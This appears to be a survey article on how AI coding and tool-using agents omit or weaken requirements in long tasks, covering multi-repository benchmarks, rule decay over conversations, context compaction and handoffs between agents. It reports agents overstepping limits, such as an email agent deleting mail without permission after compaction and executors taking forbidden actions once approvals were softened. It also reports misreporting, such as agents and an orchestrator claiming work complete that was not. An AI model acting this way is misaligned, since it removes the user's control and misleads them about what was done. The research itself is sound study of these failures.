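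The users in that test had not asked for a reminder, though, whereas the shop's developer asked for a changelog line. On tasks that involved tracking objects and settings, an explicit request raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 57.4% to 100% in short conversations, and from 31.5% to 80.6% at 40,000 tokens. TriggerBench found the same trade-off as PM-Bench. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98.2% of the warnings it should have given in short conversations, but correctly gave no warning in only 43.9% of cases where the problem had already been solved.

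It is less clear why a model overlooks text it can still read. Mittal suggests that the second task competes with the formatting rule inside the model, much as a demanding job competes for a person's attention, but did not look inside the models to check. Other work suggests that the length of the answer matters. Models choose each token by giving different weights to parts of the text so far, and these weights are called attention. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that a model's attention to the key instructions kept falling as it wrote a long text. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a model spreads its attention evenly, the influence of a fixed prompt shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of text generated. Increasing attention to the instruction made models follow it more often, but they also began to repeat it in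 their answers.

The explanation from research on human memory fits PM-Bench best where the agent has to look for a cue. An agent that never checks the clock will miss a step it remembers, just as a person would miss an appointment. The explanation fits Mittal's results less well, because many of those failures came from a rule whose scope was unclear. Neither experiment tested the most useful prediction from the human research, that a reminder works best at the moment the step falls due. Mittal put the reminder in the prompt, before the model had written anything, and PM-Bench timed its reminders by the clock rather than by the tasks.

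Agents sometimes leave out a step after reaching what looks like the main goal, as people do in post-completion errors. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, describes agents that finish the main spreadsheet and declare the job complete without sending the required text message.

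## One repository changed out of several: the WideSWE coding tasks

Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, publishes a separate library, or SDK, for each programming language. In one task, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to add the same stricter rule for continuing a trace to the Go, Python and Ruby SDKs. A trace is a record that follows one operation from system to system. The agent wrote "The target is the Go SDK" and opened the Python code only for reference. The Go SDK passed all 14 of its new tests. The Python SDK failed all 22 of its tests and the Ruby SDK failed all 13, because the agent had changed neither.

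In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 120 coding tasks that each need changes in two or three repositories. A repository holds the files and history of one project, and a large product often has many repositories. These tasks are useful for studying omissions because comparing the files before and after a run shows whether the agent changed a repository at all.

### Building the tasks

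Wang and colleagues started from the 200 most popular organisations on GitHub and picked 103 families of repositories that each support a common product. They searched 1.73 million pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) for links between repositories in the same family. After automatic filtering, they reviewed 2,188 recent groups of linked changes by hand and kept 635 that served a single feature or bug fix and needed real changes in more than one repository. Only 240 of these would run, and 192 had suitable tests for every repository. The final set has 60 bug fixes and 60 features.

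In 96 of the tasks, one repository depends on another, for example when a client program connects to a server. In the other 24, including the Sentry task, each repository needs its own version of the same behaviour.

The prompt merges the developers' original descriptions into one request, which describes the behaviour they wanted but not the code to write. The agent can open and edit every repository in its workspace, including up to 20 that need no changes, and has to work out which ones to change.

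Hidden tests then check each target repository. Some are new tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own changes. The rest are regression tests, which pass on both versions and check whether the agent has broken anything. Many of the original tests required unstated details, such as particular words in an error message. Wang and colleagues revised the tests in 88 of the 120 tasks to remove these requirements, so an agent should rarely fail because of them.

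A task counts as solved only if every target repository passes all its tests, which is joint success with each repository as one requirement. This rule makes sense when the repositories depend on each other. In one task, the Elastic Agent client has to compress its requests and Fleet Server has to accept them. Changing only the client could leave the two unable to communicate. The rule is harsher on the Sentry run, where Go users got a working feature, but the agent delivered it in only one of the three libraries requested.

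### What the agents left undone

Wang and colleagues tested seven configurations, each pairing a model with either Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold. Claude Code can also run other companies' models. Success rates ranged from 10.83% to 42.50%. The table gives the number of successful tasks out of 120, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and scaffold | Solved | Scope not recognised | Recognised but not delivered | Edited but wrong |
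|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 51 | 26 | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 45 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42 | 20 | 5 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code | 39 | 25 | 1 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 32 | 27 | 7 | 54 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 24 | 29 | 9 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 13 | 40 | 56 | 11 |

The best configuration solved at least one repository in 83.33% of tasks. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all its new tests while another did not.

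Multiplying the success rates for individual repositories accounts for most of the gap between solving one repository and solving them all. In the two-repository tasks, this configuration solved 63.08% of individual repositories. If the two outcomes were independent, it would have solved both repositories in 39.8% of tasks, and it solved both in 42.99%. But the 63.08% comes from runs that had to handle both repositories, so it already includes any harm from the extra work.

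Two of the researchers sorted the failures, starting by comparing the files. If every target repository had substantive changes, they classed the run as edited but wrong. Otherwise they read the run's record to see whether the agent had recognised the missing work. They agreed on 91.2% of runs before discussing the rest.

The **scope not recognised** category accounts for 37.68% of the best configuration's failures and 37.38% of Gemini's. The Sentry run is an example. The agent may also inspect a repository and wrongly decide that it needs no change. In a task on Swagger, a set of tools for documenting web services, Codex concluded that the library already handled lists correctly and fixed only the user interface. The library then failed all five of its new tests.

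**Recognised but not delivered** cases made up 2.90% of the best configuration's failures and 52.34% of Gemini's. In one of the two Codex cases, the agent stated that the fault was in the Godot repository, where it calls another repository named Native, but then changed only Native. In 46 of Gemini's 56 cases, it was still investigating or planning when the run ended and had not begun the requested change anywhere. On the compression task, Gemini planned both the client and server changes, made 113 calls to read or search files, and implemented neither change. Claude Opus 5 completed both.

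**Edited but wrong** is the largest category for the best configuration, at 59.42% of its failures, but accounts for only 10.28% of Gemini's. In one task, three Sentry repositories needed a new setting that accepted either a positive whole number or null, meaning no value. DeepSeek changed all three and reported that it had finished, but one repository rejected null. In another task, the agent misread the request and wrote tests based on the same misreading, so the tests passed.

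Wrong edits outnumber omissions in every configuration except Gemini's. A reminder to check every repository could therefore have prevented at most 28 of the best configuration's 69 failures, and fewer if some of those runs also contained wrong edits.

The last category, however, includes some smaller omissions. One request required Sentry's Python and Ruby libraries to preserve custom data that travels with a trace. The agent changed the Python code for web requests and the equivalent Ruby code, but it missed the Python code for Celery, a tool that runs background jobs, and that code still overwrote the data. The run counts as edited but wrong because the agent had edited both repositories. Claude Opus 5 made a similar omission when a change to Rust's build system also had to cover a Python start-up script. Wang and colleagues do not count such cases, so the number of failures involving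 omission is higher than the table shows.

The two GPT-5.6 Sol rows differ only in the scaffold. With Codex, 28 tasks failed with a target repository left without substantive changes, compared with 26 with Claude Code, so the totals give no sign that Codex generally leaves fewer repositories untouched. Its advantage comes entirely from fewer wrong edits. Rereading the request did help Codex in one pair of runs. After its tests passed in a repository called Propshaft, it reread the request and went on to change Rails, the larger web framework that the task also covered, while Claude Code changed only Propshaft.

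### One run for everything or one run each

If an agent loses track of the second repository while working on the first, giving each repository its own run might help. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex by comparing joint execution, where one run had access to all the repositories, with separate execution, where each run had access to only one target repository and the task counted as solved only if every run succeeded. They used the 89 tasks whose prompts worked unchanged in both set-ups.

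Joint execution solved 36 tasks and separate execution 32. The outcomes differed on 20 tasks:

| Task type | Solved both ways | Only jointly | Only separately | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 bug fixes | 9 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 60 features | 15 | 11 | 4 | 30 |

Separate runs did better on bug fixes and joint runs on features, but with so few reversals, both differences could be due to chance. The difference in the number of model requests is much clearer. Separate execution averaged 296.6 requests per task, compared with 94.7 for joint execution. These tasks have just over two target repositories on average, so a separate run on one repository took about 138 requests, more than a joint run on all of them. Perhaps the agent used some of those requests trying to infer what it could no longer look up.

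Separate runs recovered omitted work much more often than they corrected failed attempts. In joint execution, 73 repositories failed. Separate runs solved 12 of the 20 that the agent had not modified, but only five of the 53 that it had. The two groups contain different tasks, so some of this gap may reflect difficulty. The gap also fits the explanation that a fresh run can do work that was skipped but often fails again at a hard change.

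In separate runs, Codex completed the work on all three Sentry libraries. It also completed a task on MUI, a collection of components for building web pages, that it had failed in the joint run. In that joint run, it recognised that both Base UI and Material UI needed a repair, but it fixed Base UI, resolved a problem with that repository's test set-up, and stopped without changing Material UI. People are more likely to forget the last step of a task when they are interrupted just before it. This omission resembles that pattern, but a single run can't show that the test problem caused it.

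The separate runs also had the benefit of the researchers knowing which repositories needed changes and starting a run in each. An agent that can see only the Ruby library can't decide that Go is the target. A user who doesn't know which repositories a request affects can't divide the work this way.

Separate runs also lose information. In a task on Ansible, a tool for managing computers, one repository had to read records kept by another. In the joint run, the agent looked up how the second repository stored them and wrote a matching query. In the separate run, the agent couldn't see the second repository, guessed the wrong table and field names, and failed. In a task on the web framework Symfony, two repositories had to behave in the same way. The agent in the joint run found and corrected a difference between them, while the separate runs left errors in both. Dividing work between agents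 can also lose parts of the request, but here every separate run received the full prompt and lacked only the other repository's code.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) took the same view in a later benchmark, *CrossSWE*. They collected 171 tasks and checked that each one needs all its changes. For a task with two repositories, they ran the new tests with neither repository changed, only the first, only the second, and both. They kept the task only if the tests passed with both changes and failed in the other three cases. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.48% of the tasks.

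Chen and colleagues then split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 smaller ones, in which the agent could still read both repositories but had to change only one. The success rate rose from 58.48% to 64.55% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 52.63% to 61.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These gains are small for halving the work. If GPT-6.1 Sol's success on each half were independent, it would complete both about 42% of the time. Its actual rate of 58.48% suggests that a model able to make one half of a change can usually make the other.

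Inconsistency between repositories was still the most common type of failure, at 44.2%. Repositories can be inconsistent because the agent left one unchanged or because it made incompatible changes to both, so this figure does not measure omission alone.

### Several files in one repository

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a change requires edits to many files in one repository. Older benchmarks could hardly detect it. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, change a single file. An agent that always stopped after editing one file could therefore score up to 86%. Only the other 70 or so tasks would expose the problem, and a failure on one of those could just as easily come from a bad edit.

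Shi and colleagues built a benchmark of 170 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. The reference solutions change 11.5 source files on average, although a few very large tasks raise that figure. The largest task, from NASA's flight software, required changes to 244 files, including tests, to make the code use a new shared header file. The best agent solved 41.2% of the tasks.

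For two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, the researchers compared the number of files the agent changed with the number in the reference solution. The numbers matched closely for changes of up to about five files, but on larger changes the agents changed fewer files than the reference solutions did. Ninety percent of the agents' solutions changed about 10 files or fewer, while 90 percent of the reference solutions changed about 20 or fewer. In the runs the researchers read, agents often found and edited the central files but left call sites (places where other code uses the changed part), configuration, documentation and test data unchanged.

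The file counts are weaker evidence than the runs themselves. They compare two overall distributions, so they don't show which files an agent missed in a given task, and a good solution might change fewer files than the developers did. Failed attempts took more rounds than successful ones, and many repeatedly made an edit, failed a test and undid the edit, so the agents weren't simply giving up early.

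*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The agent had to extend the app's share function in at least five places where users can share something. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5, changed only one of them, the share panel. The tests check the text of the changes without running the app, so they might also have rejected a solution that handled all five places with one piece of shared code.

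This kind of failure was uncommon in the app, accounting for 4 to 7% of failed tasks on average and 15 to 20% of failures among the hard tasks. The success rate fell from 18% when a task needed one or two files to 2% when it needed seven or more. But larger tasks are also harder in other ways, so missed files explain only some of that drop.

Most benchmarks reset the code after each task, so an omission that their tests miss doesn't affect later tasks. *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) had agents fix a series of related bugs in the same repository, building on their own earlier work. One series came from MONAI, a library for medical imaging. The developers' fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. It later edited the right file correctly for another bug, but a test failed because the supporting changes from the earlier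 fix were missing.

In the standard set-up, agents failed 663 times on the second or third bug of a series. In 318 of those cases (48%), the same agent could fix the bug when it started from the developers' version of the code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single shared file, an earlier change that covered too little was the cause about nine times as often as one that covered too much.

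### Finding the files in very large projects

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the search for relevant files in more detail. Its 100 tasks come from formal proposals for new features in large projects such as Python and Kubernetes. On average, a proposal has about 5,000 words and the developers' changes cover 65 files. The proposals mention by name only 7.3% of the classes (named units of code) that have to change. The best of 28 agents completed 14% of the tasks.

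Peng and colleagues measured how many of the existing files changed by the developers each agent opened and edited. Depending on the agent, it opened 46.4 to 86.4% of these files and edited 36.9 to 65.0%. An agent that never opens a file needs help finding it. If it reads the file but doesn't edit it, it has either not recognised that a change is needed or failed to make it.

The researchers also divided each failed task among the causes they detected. Problems in locating code made up the largest share, about a third of the failures. Nearly all of that third came from solutions that reached some of the necessary files but missed others. Counting missed files this way probably overstates the problem. The reference solution has dozens of files, and an agent that chose a different but valid design would seldom edit exactly the same ones. If it then failed for some other reason, the failure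 could still be counted as a failure to find the code.

Three of the agents tried the tasks again with a list of files and a specification of the functions to write, both taken from the developers' solution. The share of tasks solved rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode. The specification settled design questions as well as locations, so the gains can't be attributed to the file list alone.

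### Places the request covers without naming them

An untouched file is a dropped requirement only if the request covered it. The shop request named two callers of `shipping_cost`, the checkout page and the invoice generator. If the developer had written "update everything that calls it", the request would also have covered the mobile app, which the agent could have found by searching for the function's name.

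One Xiaohongshu task with wording like this asked the agent to raise the limit on saved emojis from 300 to 999 everywhere users save them, including chat and comments, and to update the warning messages. The agent edited one file, the central manager of saved emojis, and passed four of the five tests. Tian and colleagues count the missing places as an omission. That is clearly right for the warning messages, which the request mentioned, but less clear for chat and comments, because a new limit in the central manager might already apply there.

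Other places are part of the request because the feature can't work without them. In one of Chen's examples, logins fail because two programs mishandle cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user signed in. One program has to keep the cookies as a list, and the other has to send each one separately. A user who asks for logins to work has asked for both changes, even if they have never heard of the second program.

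An agent is less clearly at fault for omitting work that only the developers' habits or their own solution called for. The most common failure in the Xiaohongshu tasks, at 54%, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company release a feature to some users first. These switches are standard in commercial apps, but a newcomer might not add one without being told. The MONAI case is also uncertain because the bug report named only two of the five files. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests in their benchmark depend on things nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports.

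The benchmarks also differ in how much information the agent gets. Shi and colleagues rewrote every task description to state which components should change, so an unchanged component in their tasks is usually a dropped requirement. In WideSWE, the agent has to work out the scope, so the unrecognised scope category includes both agents that overlooked part of the request and agents that misjudged what it implied.

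Telling an agent to look for every affected place may not be enough. Tian and colleagues tried 12 prompts with one agent. The most detailed prompt told it to identify all affected files, plan, consider unusual cases and check the result against the requirements. With that prompt, the agent completed two of the 50 tasks, compared with five for a plain prompt, although it passed slightly more of the individual tests. The numbers are small, and the detailed prompt added several instructions at once, so the instruction to find the files may not have caused the drop.

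A checklist drawn from the request has a similar limit, because it can't include places the agent hasn't discovered. An agent could tick every item and still leave the mobile app broken. Errors sometimes reveal a missed place, as when the change to `shipping_cost` breaks the checkout page. But if the mobile app is in another repository, the shop's own tests can all pass, and nothing prompts the agent to look there.

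## What happens to requirements as a task grows longer

Suppose the shop's developer keeps the agent working all afternoon and sends more requests along the way. By evening, the task could be longer in four ways:

- **Turns:** the developer and the agent have exchanged more messages.
- **Tokens in context:** the model has more text to read before each reply.
- **Steps of work:** the job needs more actions, such as opening a file or running a test.
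- **Length of output:** the agent has to write longer answers.

Token counts and the number of user messages often rise together, but they don't have to. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled three sets of records, each averaging about 100,000 tokens. The joined-up ChatGPT chats contained 257 user messages on average, the runs of a tool-using agent nine, and the research runs only one. The research runs look very short if measured by user messages, although they contained about as much text as the others.

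The number of steps an agent takes can also mislead as a measure of task length, because a struggling agent takes more of them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a task by the smallest number of actions that would complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight by this measure, even if a struggling agent needs 50 actions to do it.

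### Longer tasks contain more requirements

To see where agents break down, Wang, Bai and colleagues made tasks longer. They added steps, such as a permission check or another filter, to operating-system and database tasks. For websites and simulated robots, they joined several tasks into one. Success dropped sharply after a few additions.

Each addition also gave the agent another requirement to meet. By the product rule, an agent that completes each part 80% of the time, however late the part comes, will complete all four parts of a task only 41% of the time. A link between length and failure therefore doesn't show that the agent lost track of anything. To measure the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the number of requirements fixed while the task grows.

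Researchers can also keep the input the same length and vary how many items a model has to track. In one such experiment that Kutomanov summarises, models read a stream of updates to named values and had to give the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names to track, but was right less than 5% of the time with 46.

Kutomanov also describes LongGenBench, a test of long output in which the prompt set requirements for particular places in an answer of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Models began to stray from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens. In the 16,000-token answers, Qwen2-72B met only 24% of the requirements tied to a place.

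### Keeping to a rule for 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested rules that had to hold throughout a conversation. They took the rules from real chats with AI models. Typical ones limit an answer to 100 words or ban pronouns. They removed rules that suited too few tasks, rules that judge models disagreed about, and rules that models tend to follow without being told, which left 1,446. The last filter makes it harder for a model to earn credit for a rule it has ignored.

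They then created 200 imaginary users with 50 questions each, and repeated the conversations with the rules arriving in different ways. A judge model checked every answer against every rule in force, and an answer counted as a joint success only if it satisfied all of them. The table shows how far the joint success score fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

| How the rules arrived | Average fall, 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
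|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Gemini was the best model. The paper's introduction gives the falls as more than 11% for one rule and more than 38% for several, but the first figure appears to be Gemini's and the second the average. The average fall was 26% for one rule and 38% for several, while Gemini's was 11–12% for one rule and 25% for several.

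The 63% fall is partly due to the increase in the number of rules. Those conversations began with one rule and ended with three, so joint success would have fallen even if the models had forgotten nothing. It is fairer to compare only the turns after the third rule arrived, when the models had three rules whether they had received them all at the start or one at a time. Accuracy was lower when the rules had arrived one at a time, even though the added rules had been in force for fewer turns. Spreading requirements over a conversation therefore seems to lower accuracy, apart from the effect of having more rules.

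When the only rule is given at the start, the number of rules stays fixed. But the researchers cut the earliest messages when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so some models may no longer have had the rule in their input. This can't explain the 27% fall in the random conversations, where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns, but the changing number of rules could explain some of it.

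Whenever a new rule replaced the old one partway through a conversation, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The models could still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but had trouble keeping to one they had received some time earlier. After each replacement, accuracy also tended to fall faster than it had at the start, perhaps because the earlier answers, written to other rules, influenced the new ones.

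Restating an old instruction might work if giving a new one does. Kutomanov describes a test with up to 20 turns in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share satisfied by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

### Banned bullet points and required incident numbers

A long conversation may affect some rules more than others. In an April 2026 study, Gamage compared required actions with prohibitions, which Gamage calls "omission constraints" because a model obeys them by leaving something out. The term does not refer to dropped requirements.

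The model investigated a fault in a web application and, early in the conversation, read a file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required every response to include a status label, an audit tag and the incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a full report on the incident. Gamage published separate results for each rule for four models. The table gives their compliance in ordinary conversations, with each figure based on about 30 conversations.

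| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while required actions hold. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell steeply in two models and unevenly in a third, while Gemma never broke it. Compliance with the other four bans stayed at 90% or higher in every model except Mistral, where it fell from 100% to 53% on code blocks and from 100% to 87% on headings. Required actions did not always hold either, as Qwen left the audit tag out of more than half of its reports at every length.

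Models often use bullet points in this kind of report, so the ban goes against a habit. The incident number is easier to keep, because every earlier response that includes it gives the model an example to copy. Lapses can spread the same way, since the model's own bullet points stay in the conversation. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from a loss of attention to the rules.

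Mittal found that models followed prohibitions well within a single answer, which seems to conflict with Gamage's result. But the prohibitions they followed best in Mittal's study were bans on particular words, and Gamage's ban on "however" also held throughout. The difference may depend as much on what the rule bans as on the length of the conversation.

Gamage also tried to separate the effect of turns from the effect of tokens, using data from the whole experiment, including conversations lengthened with extra tool descriptions. The number of tokens predicted failure, but the number of turns made no clear difference.

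### New requests added to a coding project

In code, unlike in conversation, a finished change stays in the files until someone breaks it. Feng and colleagues studied this with FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 programming tasks that grow over two to eight stages. In one task, the user of a drawing program asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connectors to reroute when a shape moves. After each stage, tests check the new behaviour and everything requested before it.

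When a request contained information that the agent could not have had earlier, the 12 models fulfilled the request on the first response in 77.3% of cases, but met all the requirements given so far in only 69.1%. The difference comes from 76 of the 927 responses, which did the new work but left an earlier requirement unfinished or broken.

Reporting the failures didn't help much. When a stage failed its tests and the agent received a report of the problem, the agent got everything working within two more attempts only 15.4% of the time. In a chat application task, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage, then introduced an error in the second that stopped the program from running properly. It kept adding features through four more stages without fixing the error, and finished with one of six requirements working.

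The researchers assigned one main cause to each of the 263 failures that remained after correction. They attributed only 15 (about 6%) to the agent leaving out requested behaviour, failing to find the relevant code or making no relevant change. Most failures involved incorrect behaviour, code that wouldn't run, or new code that the rest of the program never used. The main cause was always the earliest mistake, so the count may miss later omissions.

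FeatureLoop also provides evidence that longer sessions are not always worse. Agents completed 51.6% of tasks when they received the requirements in stages, compared with 40.3% when they received them all at once. All 12 models did better with stages, although the staged sessions used an average of 12.1 million tokens, compared with 6.9 million for the others.

SEQUOR found the opposite, with models doing worse when rules arrived one at a time. This is probably because a SEQUOR model has to satisfy every rule again in each answer, while a coding agent can finish one feature, leave it in the files and concentrate on the next. Each new message also sends the coding agent back to the project when it would otherwise have stopped.

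### Taking over a project

An agent that joins a project midway has to work out from old messages which requirements still apply. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take It from Here*, collected 44 real projects involving software, documents and circuit boards, with histories of 18 to 1,075 messages. For 37 requests from seven of these projects, they could test the finished work. Six combinations of model and scaffold attempted each request, making 222 attempts under each condition:

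| What the agent received along with the project | Average messages | Fully delivered |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the whole history | 187 | 11 of 222 (4.95%) |
| The request and only the relevant messages | 9 | 6 of 222 (2.70%) |
| No request, but a correct list of requirements that included the requested change | None | 18 of 222 (8.11%) |

Cutting the history to about nine messages did not help, so its length was probably not the main obstacle. Even with a correct list, only 9% of attempts passed the test of the requested change, although 91% preserved the earlier requirements that the tests covered.

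Agents were also asked to write down the requirements before and after each new request. In 312 cases the agent had enough information to proceed, but no combination produced an updated list that matched in every detail, which is a strict standard. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the right requirements with wrong details in 79 cases, and its list had missing or extra requirements in another 177.

In one case, a client wanted the battery connector on a circuit board moved to the back, opposite the USB-C port. Opus first listed the existing requirements correctly, including eight mounting holes for M2.5 screws. Later in the same response, it wrote an updated list that contained only the battery connector, although the client had not withdrawn the requirements for the holes. The finished board failed because the connector faced the wrong way, but it passed the checks on earlier requirements, so the incomplete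 list may not have harmed the design.

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same change with a correct list. It updated the design summary to put the connector on the back, but delivered the board file unchanged. Here the agent clearly dropped the requirement, although anyone who read only the summary would have thought the work was done.

### Compaction

In their study of lengthened tasks, Wang and colleagues also distinguish between information that the model overlooks and information that is missing from its input. In one example of overlooked information, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database. The agent later proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in the conversation. In an example of missing information, an agent scrolls through a long list of contributors and loses the earlier figures because they no longer fit in the context window.

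Compaction can cause the second kind of failure, because the summary that replaces the earlier conversation may leave an instruction out. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded this way does not reach the model later in the session. An agent may be able to reopen a file, but a user's instruction often exists only in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* using instructions about how to do a task, which they call side constraints. The instruction to leave `legacy_rates.py` alone in the shop request is an example. Summaries usually focus on the goal, the current state and the next steps, and a side constraint is none of these. A summary might be more likely to keep the changelog line because it is a next step, but the study did not test deferred requirements.

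The first experiment used an email agent running gpt-oss-120b. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act without permission. After the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

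The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%). Restating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary could also change the task itself. In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

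In a broader test, the researchers placed one of 15 constraints in the first user message of a long conversation and checked whether it survived. The compaction methods kept only 17% of constraints on average, and keeping just the five most recent turns preserved none. Results also varied widely with the material. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst.

This experiment isolates the effect of length because the number of constraints stayed at one. In the tool-using agent's 10,000-token conversations, retention reached about 90%. It fell as the conversations grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so each had to cover up to ten times as much material.

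The ChatGPT conversations were artificial. Each one joined more than 100 unrelated chats, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an instruction from the first chat as out of date. But the loss also occurred in real coding runs that the researchers had not joined together. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints from the original bug reports and feature requests. Keeping the last five turns preserved 17.5%, partly because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked. Most of the summarising models were small or are now old, so leading agents may lose less.

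The researchers then stored the constraints separately and added them to the summary after compaction. This kept more than 90% of them in all three controlled settings. When a follow-up question offered one choice that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, models chose the first 93.4 to 96.3% of the time. Asking the summariser to preserve constraints was less effective, keeping fewer than 40% in the joined-up chats, compared with 90.3% for the separate list.

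## Requirements weakened in handoffs between agents

An agent that continues after compaction at least wrote the earlier work itself. A subagent starts from a brief that an orchestrator wrote for it, and it often sees nothing else of the user's request. Suppose the shop's developer asks for gift wrapping:

1. Offer gift wrapping on the checkout page.
2. Show the charge for it on the invoice.
3. Print a gift-wrap mark on the packing slip.
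4. Subtract the paper used from the warehouse stock.
5. If a customer cancels the wrapping, refund the charge and put the paper back in stock.
6. Do not switch the option on for customers until the warehouse manager approves it.

The orchestrator gives one subagent the website, with requirements 1, 2 and 6 in its brief, and another the warehouse software, with requirements 3 and 4. It leaves requirement 5, which concerns both halves of the system, out of both briefs. The first subagent adds the option and the invoice line, leaves the option switched off and reports its part complete. The second finishes the packing slip and the stock count and also reports its part complete. Both reports are true, and the orchestrator finds nothing missing when it compares them with its briefs, so it tells the developer that everything is ready for the manager's approval.

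Neither subagent could have caught the omission. Only the orchestrator falsely claimed the task was complete, and it could have avoided this by comparing the work with the original request instead of with its own briefs.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) presents an influential taxonomy of such failures. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as failures involving specification, coordination between agents, and verification. The gift-wrap omission arguably involves all three, since the briefs were incomplete, the subagents never exchanged information and the final check used the wrong list. Labelling real failures is hard for models. In *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-120b had an F1 score of 17.8% on MAST, a benchmark from Cemri's team, and 27.2% when it also received a map of which errors tend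 to lead to others.

### A missing approval becomes a formality

The orchestrator could also have passed on requirement 6 in a weaker form. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this kind of loss in invented office tasks. In one, an agent has to send a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline, but the security team has not approved sharing it. Each run had three stages:

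1. A reviewer read the full record and identified the missing approval.
2. A second model call wrote a handoff.
3. An executor, which saw the handoff but not the full policy record, chose an action.

The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any loss of a requirement happened after the review. In the vendor example, the approval appeared in the handoff as "a formality that will be completed after", with a note that it should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. Nobody had tried to get the approval, so the requirement was dropped even though it was still mentioned in the handoff.

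For comparison, the researchers ran direct-state controls, in which the handoff kept the original condition intact. It included an instruction to stop and specified what was missing, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. Every control kept the constraint, and no executor took a forbidden action.

Each of the other handoffs went through one of five kinds of transformation. Where the researchers tried several versions of one kind, the table gives the version that weakened the most constraints.

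| Transformation | What happens to the condition | Constraint deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Repeated shortening removes details or turns a stop into a caveat | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | The approval becomes something for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk drown out the objection | 76.4% | 33.3% |
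| Plan assimilation | The condition becomes a change to a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | An earlier approval or exception stands in for a current one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A constraint counts as deactivated if the handoff lost it, softened it or left out details needed to act on it. Compression deactivated more constraints than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions, because a handoff that omits a detail such as the fallback can still stop the executor from taking the forbidden action.

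Ownership deferral is more dangerous because it replaces a named person's duty with a check that the next agent may or may not make. In the shop, requirement 6 could weaken like this over three handoffs:

- "The warehouse manager still has to approve the option."
- "Someone should check with the warehouse before launch."
- "The warehouse check is a formality, so launch on Friday."

Each version is a plausible paraphrase of the one before, but the first no longer forbids anything, the second omits the manager, and the third implies that approval has already been given.

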